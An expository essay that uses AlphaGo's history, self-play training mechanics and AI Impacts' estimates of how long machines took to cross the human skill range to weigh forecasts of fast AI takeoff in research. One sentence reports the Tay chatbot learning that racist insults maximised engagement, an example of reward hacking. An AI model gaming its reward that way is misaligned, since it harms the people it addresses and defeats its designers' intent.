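# Whether self-play games are a misleading reference class for AI research capability

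## The argument from Go and the objection to it

Self-play trains a computer program by having it practise a game or other task against copies of itself. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used it to build Go programs that overtook the best human players within about two years. Some forecasters expect scientific research to follow the same pattern, with AI systems becoming far better than people at research soon after they become about as good. Critics reply that Go is unusually easy for a machine to practise, so its history is a poor guide to research.

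The dispute is over a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. An engineer who estimates the cost of a bridge from earlier bridges, for example, would get a different estimate from tunnels. The human range in a skill runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best human. A crossing is a machine's passage through that range, or through a stated segment of it. The segment needs stating because the two years in Go cover only the stretch from professional level to beyond the world champion, and programs had already spent decades at amateur level.

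### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago and has over 40 million players, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*. Before DeepMind built its AlphaGo program, computers played only as well as amateurs, and experts thought a win over an elite professional was at least ten years away, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. Top professionals could give the best programs a three-stone head start and still win, according to a short history from the University of Alberta. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though only 3–2 in blitz. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it afterward, according to Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017). In October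 2017 Silver and Hassabis, in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a successor that used no human expertise; it was given the rules but no human games, according to Colyer (2017) in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. After three days of self-play it was stronger than any human, and it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

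Within days, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, drew a general lesson from the result. He had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about how fast AI would advance. Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors each adding a piece over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to leap far beyond human ability within a few hours to a few years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The debaters called such a leap "foom".

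Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side. People had spent centuries building up Go knowledge, including standard corner sequences, tactics, and experts who taught children from an early age. DeepMind discarded all of it and the program got stronger. On Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson, accumulated specialist knowledge keeps any single AI project from advancing quickly, because each project has to acquire it piece by piece from many suppliers. No such barrier appeared in Go. Yudkowsky was equally impressed that Go programs went in two years from never threatening a professional to being so strong that their makers lost interest in the contest. Human engineers achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, without any version of AlphaGo designing its successor. Yudkowsky expects AI systems that improve AI systems to make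 progress faster still, so he concluded that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

He raised the self-play objection himself, conceding that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything from the rules and its own games. But human players had the same closed system, and they took centuries to do what AlphaGo Zero did in three days. He argued that research would be slow for a fast learner only if the world contained many facts that take a long time to learn however fast the learner thinks, and if AI systems also couldn't quickly absorb what people have already discovered. He wanted both sides to write down these assumptions and watch for evidence against them.

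This answer shows only that a closed system is not enough to make a learner fast, since it did not make people fast. The objection rests on a different claim, that the program could not have been so fast without one. "Three days" is also a misleading measure of how much the program practised. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post estimated that someone who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, more than a hundred such lifetimes, at nearly 70,000 games an hour. The same reader estimated that all Go players in history had played some 5 trillion games, a million times the program's total, and inferred that the program had learned far more from each game than civilisation had. Other commenters doubted the comparison, because strong players learn mostly from analysis, set problems and discussion. The game counts are therefore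 weak evidence about who learns better from a given amount of experience, though they do show how much experience a fast simulation can provide in three days.

Hanson's reply hardly mentioned self-play. He asked how much anyone can learn from one program about systems with a scope as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. In his experience of software, most real problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought progress averaged over all domains was so slow that broad human-level AI might be centuries off. He acknowledged that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

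Language models have since weakened one part of Hanson's case, the idea that breadth must come from a complicated assembly of parts. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the same post that much of Yudkowsky's description fitted the model too, since a plain, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had beaten various specialised programs. Yet GPT-3 learned by predicting text that people had written, so it relied heavily on accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had done without. Another commenter had expected this in 2017, arguing that most of what any person knows comes from other people and that the same would be true of a general AI.

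Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later took up the gradualist side, attributed the jump in Go to a lack of interest in AI, which left too few people working on it to fill in the intermediate steps. He expects far fewer jumps like AlphaGo's once trillions of dollars go into the field. He prefers the comparison to chess, where programs improved gradually. Astral Codex Ten uses an old name for this kind of exchange, "reference class tennis", because there are so many things to compare AI to that each side can always answer with another one. It is more useful to ask which features of Go made progress so fast, and then whether AI research shares them.

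### What made Go convenient

AI researchers were already asking this question in the months after AlphaGo Zero. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a Berkeley doctoral student who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the celebrated results came from settings that programmers could simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn basic physics in simulation, but the simulation misses the details of touch, so the arm still needs real-world practice to screw on a bottle cap.

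Irpan (2018), an engineer at Google, gave a fuller list of the properties that successes in reinforcement learning tended to share. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that makes actions followed by higher scores more likely. In the successful cases, it was easy to generate almost unbounded experience, the program could play against itself, and there was a clean score that it could learn from and could not game. It also helped if researchers had simplified the problem and if feedback came often. Irpan thought that none of these properties was strictly required, but that learning was easier when a problem had more of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, added that in Go both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a program can list every legal move.

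Self-play works in Go largely because of three conditions. First, Go has a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action, which takes little compute to run. A trial, meaning one complete attempt from start to scored outcome, therefore requires nothing to happen in the real world. Second, the scoring is exact, because the rules determine who won and a program can raise its score only by winning. Third, self-play can generate as many new games as computing time allows, always against an opponent of matching strength. The third condition depends on the first two, because a program learns from these games only if the simulator follows the rules correctly and the scorer identifies the right winner.

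Outside games, each of these conditions can fail on its own. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people. By his account, Tay learned that racist insults engaged them best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a program earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Simulators can also fall short. Waymo, the self-driving car company, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, compared with 20 million on real roads. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* cites those figures as a sign of both the value and the limits of simulation, because a good enough simulation gets much harder to build as the task grows more complex.

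DeepMind's own description of a suitable problem is less strict than the critics' list. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) asked for a massive space of possibilities to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A problem with enough data can therefore qualify without a simulator, as protein structure prediction shows. In 2018 Quanta Magazine raised the possibility that a machine might train on this problem as a kind of game, by trying to beat its own best score. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in 2020 by learning from structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory, using existing data in place of self-play.

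One of the successes Irpan discussed was itself AI research. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, and after about 12,800 trials the method produced designs as good as the best then known. Each trial meant training a whole network, which takes far more time and computation than playing a game of Go. But the score was the network's accuracy on examples held back from training, which was what the researchers wanted to improve. Such methods can therefore work for some AI research, and the objection applies most strongly to open-ended research, in which choosing the question and judging the result are part of the work.

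### Why the speed matters

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from 2026, still uses the comparison, presenting AlphaGo as the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play, and as a source of insight into how more general AI systems might learn. The comparison also matters for some AI safety plans, which would have systems of roughly human ability do alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. These plans need AI to stay near the human level long enough for the systems to do useful work and for people to check it. If AI's research ability improves the way its Go ability did, that period might be very short. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a slow advance leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden one requires the necessary theory to be ready beforehand,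 without trial and error.

How much the Go case can say about research depends on four questions.

1. Was the crossing fast? The professional segment took about two years, but part of the jump came from hardware. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* estimates that AlphaGo on a single machine with one graphics processor would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the strongest earlier programs.

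2. Did the three conditions cause it? Go had simple rules and an exact result long before 2015, and an IBM engineer had a checkers program practising against itself in the 1950s, yet Go programs remained amateurs for decades. The conditions may have been necessary, but something else had to change. Nor did the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rely on self-play alone, since it had first studied tens of thousands of human games.

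3. Does research lack them? Network design had an exact score, and other parts of research may have one too. Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, draws a similar line when he writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, beyond finding a new strategy within it.

4. Can people supply them where they are missing? Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that self-play and other ways of using very large amounts of computing power would become more and more important. If engineers can build simulators and scorers for the parts of research that now lack them, research may stay slow only until they have done so.

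## How self-play produced superhuman Go players

Around 2015, programs began to use Go's simple rules and exact result in a new way. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the change to two earlier advances. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling promising lines of play instead of trying every move, and Go programs became much stronger. Then in 2013 faster graphics processors let researchers train neural networks to play video games, after years in which most of the field had considered such networks too slow and inaccurate for games. AlphaGo combined the two methods. AlphaGo Zero reduced the combination to one repeated cycle, in which a search improves on a network's choices and training then moves the network closer to what the search found.

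### One training cycle

The cycle starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters change during training. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper, the network takes the current board and its recent history and outputs a probability for every possible move, including a pass, and a win estimate, v. The estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0.3 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. The parameters are random at first, so both outputs are useless.

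The program looks ahead before moving instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. It can't check every possible continuation. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a board of 361 points and a game of 300 moves give something like 361 to the power of 300 of them. Tree search explores a tiny part of these by building a tree of future positions, one position at a time. Each step, called a simulation, starts from the current board and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The program then uses the win estimate to update its average for each move along the path, reversing the estimate's sign at every other move because one player's gain is the other's loss.

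To decide which move is most promising, the program gives each available move a score and takes the highest. The AlphaGo Zero paper states the rule only as a proportionality. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes out a full version for KataGo, his open-source Go program. For a move a in a position s, the score is:

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average win estimate from the simulations that have gone through move a, and P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which gives a larger bonus to moves with a high probability but few visits. KataGo sets c to 1.1.

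Suppose that c is 1, that there are three possible moves, and that the search has made ten visits, so √N(s) is about 3.162.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.716 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

Although A has the better average, the search tries B next because it has visited B only twice. If that visit leaves B's average at 0.4, B's score drops to 0.649 while A's rises to 0.721, and the search goes back to A. If the averages stayed the same, the search would not try C until about the fortieth visit. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds.

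When the search stops, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. In the example, A has 80% of the ten visits, B has 20% and C has none, whereas the network had given them 60%, 30% and 10%. π becomes the training target for the network's move probabilities, and the program also picks its move by drawing at random from π. A temperature setting, τ, controls how strongly the draw favors the most-visited moves by raising each count to the power 1/τ. With τ at 1 the shares are unchanged, and lowering τ to 0.5 raises A's share to 94%.

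The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one side resigns because its win estimate has fallen too low, or the game reaches a maximum length. The rules then decide the winner. Every position in the game receives a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, in small steps that reduce a quantity called the loss:

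l = (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. If v was 0.3, the error is 0.49 after a win and 1.69 after a loss. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's. It multiplies each visit share by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. In the example it comes to 0.65, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network gave the moves 80%, 20% and 0%. The last term, regularisation, is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant, λ. It discourages the network from fitting the recorded games too closely.

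The updated network then guides the next games. Because its probabilities and win estimates are better, the same number of simulations produces stronger play and better targets again. DeepMind's Elo ratings show how much of the search's skill the network learned. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the time. After a 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and 176 graphics processors, rated 3,144. The network therefore came close to that level without looking ahead, though it still needed search to reach its full strength.

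### An improved target at every move

Jang explained why a simpler method, training on the winner's moves in games between two versions of a program, teaches very little. Suppose two almost identical versions play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because it happened to find a better move in a single game. Only one of the 30,000 recorded moves is worth copying, and the results don't show which one. Tree search gives the network a separate correction for every move, in lost games as well as won ones. Each correction is also more detailed than a single recommended move, because the network trains on the whole set of visit shares.

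Jang likes the method mainly because training never starts from a success rate of zero, where a learner has to stumble on its first success before it can improve. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, described the opposite case of an untrained language model that tries to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 words and is told only whether each guess is right. It would need something like 100,000 guesses to arrive at "blue".

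The pass rate, or share of trials that succeed, limits how much a learner can get from wins and losses. Each result carries one bit of information when a win and a loss are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average when the pass rate is 1%. In self-play the pass rate stays near 50% without any effort by the designers, because the opponent is always as strong as the program. Even two programs that move at random produce a winner in every game.

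At the beginning of training, search cannot yet improve the network's moves. Patel suggested, and Jang agreed, that early training mainly teaches the network to predict winners from finished games. The last positions of a game are the easiest to judge, and once the network can judge them, search carries that information back to earlier positions and starts to find better moves. Jang called the improvement a heuristic because search can recommend worse moves than the network would choose alone if the win estimates are poor or there are too few simulations.

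For comparison, DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Imitating people gives a network little means of surpassing them, whereas a self-play network learns to imitate its own search, which improves as the network does.

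### Where the three conditions enter

The program uses the simulator mostly during search. If a game lasts 200 moves, 1,600 simulations per move add up to 320,000 steps of look-ahead for a single game. Each step requires the program to compute what the board would look like after moves that nobody has played. The program therefore needs more than fast games. It must be able to return to the same position and try a different move any number of times. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, lists perfect knowledge of the rules among the few things its program, AlphaZero, was given. The search used the rules to compute each new position, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. A later program, MuZero, learned its own simulator.

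The scorer supplies z once per game. The win estimates are trained on z and the search relies on the win estimates, so a scoring mistake would spread through the whole cycle. Even in Go, programmers had to do work to make the scoring exact. Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are as good as captured, which is a matter of judgement. Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count stones and surrounded points mechanically. Jang showed a position where these rules would credit White with points that any experienced player would give to Black, so a program has to play on and capture the stones.

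Resignation saves time but replaces the exact result with the program's own estimate. Jang warned that if programs always resign early, late-game positions disappear from the training data and the network loses its ability to evaluate them. The search then passes the errors in its estimates back up the tree. He suggested forbidding resignation in about 10% of games so that the training data always includes some exact results.

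In self-play, each updated network generates new training data by playing the next batch of games, and this can continue without limit. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new version to generate games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the previous best version. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters.

The selection rule also needs a limited set of moves that the search can try repeatedly, because it relies on counts of how often each move has been tried. Critics often omit this requirement when they list Go's advantages. Jang gave it as one reason the method has not transferred easily to language models. A model that reasons in words will almost never produce the same step twice, so the counts can't guide its search. Jang did not rule out look-ahead search returning in another form, and he thought it might suit mathematics better than business negotiation,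 since a mathematician can back up and compare different paths. Parts of research may therefore be open to this kind of search even if research as a whole is not.

### Games, hardware and later savings

AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole range of human skill in a three-day training run. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners are taught early about ladders, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

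| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | about 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the short run of AlphaGo Zero |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | 19 days | 239 wins in 400 games against ELF OpenGo |

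AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also had human games and hand-designed inputs. It had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, so a program could become superhuman with or without human data. Better network engineering also made the programs stronger. When DeepMind trained several designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the older AlphaGo's two networks into one added about another 600.

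AlphaZero used far more chips to generate games than to train its network. In the preprint, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), generated the games, and 64 newer-generation TPUs trained the network. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer Go run in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with 5,000 TPUs for games and 16 for training over 13 days. That version won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data eightfold by rotating and reflecting every position, but AlphaZero's designers left this out for all three games because chess positions do not allow it.

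Each game took little computing, but Patel estimated that AlphaGo Zero's whole training run took about 3×10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than any other AI model of its time. Later programs needed much less. Jang credited KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in computing. Wu, KataGo's creator, reported a 50-fold reduction compared with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. ELF OpenGo used about 74 years of graphics-processor time, while KataGo used about 1.4 years on fewer than 30 processors.

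Wu saved some computation by varying the length of KataGo's searches, because the two things the network has to learn need different training data. Each game yields only one win or loss for training the win estimate, so many quick games would be best for that. The move probabilities need long searches, because a short search rarely departs from what the network already suggested. KataGo therefore ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and it recorded only the long ones for training. Wu also had the network predict which player would end up owning each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of ownership identifies that corner, which the result alone doesn't.

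To measure what each change contributed, Wu ran shorter training runs, each with one change removed. Training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without the ownership and score predictions, and 1.55 times as long without the inputs and shortcuts specific to Go. The measured factors multiply to about 9, well short of the 50-fold gain. Wu suspected that his two-day tests understated the gains, and he attributed part of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

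KataGo still played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its short run. Shorter searches and smaller early networks reduced the computing each game required, but this does not show that a program can become as strong from a few thousand games. In a field where every trial takes weeks, the number of trials needed would still be the obstacle. These efficiency gains may not carry over fully even to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took KataGo as its closest precedent, but cautioned that the best way to divide computing between more games and more searching can differ between Go and chess.

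Jang's own project cost far less still, at about $3,000 for the final training run and $4,000 for earlier experiments. But he trained his program against KataGo, and when the interview was recorded he was still checking whether it could learn from scratch. He said that being first always takes much more computing than catching up. His budget is a poor guide to the cost of a first success in a new field, where there is no strong program to train against.

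### Opponents that self-play does not prepare for

A program can be far stronger than any person and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against others. The researchers built theirs on KataGo's network design and training improvements. KataGo's design protected it against some weaknesses known from earlier Go programs. Its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, about thirty times as long as Wu's original run.

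The training cycle suggests how such a weakness can survive so much practice. Training corrects the network's errors only in positions that come up in self-play. If neither copy of the program ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the network's win estimate there is a guess based on positions that may only look similar. Search offers limited protection because it uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to. It would correct the estimate if it reached the end of the game, but in the middle of a game the end is usually too far away. Self-play programs do add random noise to the move probabilities so that the search tries unexpected moves, but Wu observed that nearly all of these moves are bad, and that even a good one may look bad at first and not be examined further.

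Jang said in the interview that self-play in Go seems to approach an equilibrium strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against a best-playing opponent, and that no human strategy appears able to beat it. KataGo's losses to an adversary show that it had not reached such an equilibrium. Its record against people and other programs measures its strength against opponents who are trying to play good Go, which an adversary doesn't need to do. The simulator was perfect and the adversary won under the rules, so the losses came from gaps in what KataGo had practised, not from reward hacking.

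Designers can broaden self-play training beyond the games a program would normally play. KataGo varied the rules and the board size at random during training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a method that starts some games from stored positions, so that the program trains on situations its usual openings would not produce. Jang recommended training mostly on positions the program would reach, plus some it might drift into, using search to find the way back. He also found that if too much of the data comes from positions the program would never reach, the network uses its capacity on them and may play worse in ordinary games. Designers therefore have to choose which unusual positions to include, and an adversary trained afterwards can look for the ones they missed.

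## How long machines took to cross the human range

AlphaGo Zero's three days were the length of one training run. People had been writing Go programs since 1968, and DeepMind built on their work. A forecast about research should instead use the time a whole field took to cross the human range. In October 2020 AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the pace of AI progress, published estimates of this for several skills, counting the years from the first machine that could match a beginner to the first that could match or beat the best people. The three board games it covered each took more than thirty years.

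### From beginner to champion

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the start of the crossing to some time before 1987 and the end to 2017. The end date is firmer. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 doesn't prove that it was stronger overall, so Grace also used AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 result against the May version. If the May version could have won just over 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half. The start date rests on informed guesses, some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

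Public matches provide some evidence about the middle of the human range. Go beginners start at about 30 kyu and improve to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an eleven-stone head start, and Handtalk won two of the three games. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, converts that result to a strength of about 6 kyu, the level of an intermediate amateur.

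*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. It counts from 1957, when the Bernstein program became the first to play complete games, at an Elo rating of about 800, which is a beginner's level. That rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The count ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, stood at 2851. AI Impacts chose not to end the count in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for the same reason that Grace did not rely on the Ke Jie match alone. Counting to 1997 would still give 40 years. Programs kept improving at a similar pace after passing the best human. They gained about 43 points a year between 800 and 2902, and about 47 a year from there to 3558 in 2020.

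Machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, though AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) warns that the data behind this figure are somewhat unreliable. The period runs from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him in a match.

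StarCraft is a real-time video game of war and resource management in which players normally can't see what their opponents are doing. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, says the crossing took about 21 years, although the start and end dates, 1998 and 2018, are twenty years apart. People who write StarCraft programs told AI Impacts privately that a program could probably have beaten a novice in 1998, the year the game came out. The end date is that of a match in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, who apparently placed 13th in that year's championship standings. The 2018 date therefore marks when a program reached a high professional level, not when it beat the best player. Even that level is disputed, because AlphaStar could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected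 difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks the critics who attributed the win to this advantage were mostly right. A year after the match, DeepMind claimed that a new version could defeat 99.8% of players, though not the very best, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

Machines crossed the human range quickly only in image classification. In the ImageNet contest, a program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows and scores a point if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used the median score of five untrained people as the lower mark. That median was 81%, and their scores ranged from 74% to 89%. The upper mark was 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. A neural network called AlexNet passed the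 lower mark in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the upper mark in 2015 with 95.5%. The crossing took three years, after at least fourteen years in which programs did worse than untrained people.

Seven people are a small sample for estimating the human range. AlexNet would not have entered that range in 2012 if AI Impacts had used the best of the five beginners, rather than a lower mark, as the bottom of it. The three years measure only how long programs took to master ImageNet, which may be easier than the real-world object recognition it stands for. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), although object-recognition models did well on existing datasets, people still outperformed them in real-world use, partly because researchers had no measure of how difficult an image was.

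### From professional to beyond the best

The two years that impressed Yudkowsky cover only a narrow range at the top of the Go scale. Computer-go.info's conversion counts each amateur grade as one handicap stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone, and it puts the lowest professional grade at about 6⅓ amateur dan. A beginner at 30 kyu is then about 35 stones below the weakest professional, who is less than three stones below the strongest. Programs had covered more than nine-tenths of the distance from beginner to strongest professional before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, though the last few stones may have been harder to gain than the earlier ones.

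Chess programs took much longer to cover the corresponding range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that they needed roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. If professional level begins at 2200, the last 600 points would have taken about sixteen years at that pace. This is a reasonable estimate because the rise was fairly even in the period with good records. Sixteen years is about eight times the figure for Go, so a fast finish is not typical even of board games.

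Outside board games, the evidence is mixed. IBM's Watson took two or three years, ending in 2011, to go from the level of a weaker champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best players. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. StarCraft programs stayed well below professional level for years. When DeepMind took up the sequel, StarCraft II, in 2016, a writer for Game Developer expected that closing the remaining gap would take several more years, but AlphaStar closed it in about two.

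Machines were slow to cross the human range in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that the first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones. This was already close to specialists, who averaged 82% and 95%. Google's algorithm matched a panel of eight specialists in 2016. Johnson says the crossing took around ten years, but 1996 to 2016 is twenty. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven other algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Most did no better than human graders, and the share of disease they caught ranged from 51% to 86%.

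Which part of the human range matters depends on the forecast. The climb from novice to competent researcher matters for predicting when AI will first be useful to a laboratory. The argument from Go concerns the later climb, from equaling an ordinary researcher to surpassing the best. Safety plans that rely on AI staying near human level for a while also depend on how long this later climb takes. Two years is the right figure to take from Go for that climb, and the question is then whether the top of the research scale is as narrow as the top of the Go scale.

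Yudkowsky has argued that human abilities in general occupy a narrow band, and he illustrates this with a diagram that puts a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. AI Impacts disagrees, partly because of evidence about research itself. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly claims that in many kinds of mental work, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best. If research is like this, the gap between ordinary researchers and the best makes up most of the human range, compared with about 7% in Go.

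Output is an imperfect guide, though. A researcher may publish ten times as much as another because of better training or skills that have little to do with intelligence, and a machine might not need ten times the improvement to match that. AI Impacts warns against inferring much from how widely people differ. It points out that breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but engineers learn little from this about how to improve a working machine. Shockley's figures make slow progress through the top of the human range in research more plausible than the Go scale alone would suggest, but they don't show how many years it would take.

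### How sudden AlphaGo was

In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Manning, then treasurer of the British Go Association, recalls that DeepMind wanted him for a week in October 2015 but made him sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him why. The reason was AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. Most people learned of the match the following January, and to them a program that could beat a professional seemed to have appeared suddenly.

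People who read the technical papers had more warning. Irpan (2016), in *DeepMind Go*, was not surprised, because DeepMind had released an earlier Go paper in December 2014, ten days after two other researchers published similar work. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that Facebook's program had gained two or three dan grades within months, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by one year.

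DeepMind's own tests also show a range of intermediate strengths. Brundage points out that the team ran AlphaGo on anything from a single machine to a large cluster, and that hardware alone moved its rating from about 2200, an amateur's level, to well over 3000, a professional's. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*, by contrast, argues that Go programs had stalled before AlphaGo, and that even the most powerful supercomputer would have made Crazy Stone only a little better. The two accounts are compatible if the new neural networks were what allowed extra hardware to improve play so much.

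In a 2021 debate on forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's self-taught Go program was ahead of the earlier trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. He put the program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is sixteen years' worth of progress in about five and would put it eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware it used during play, and something more because self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top. His final guess was about ten years, up from the five or six he had first granted.

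Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists choose their measure of progress after the fact. Christiano had first measured Go skill in handicap stones, which make the professional grades look close together. Yudkowsky thought that going from 5 dan amateur to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap on any sensible scale. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before anyone knew the outcome. The choice of measure did matter, since Christiano's estimate nearly doubled when he switched from stones to Elo.

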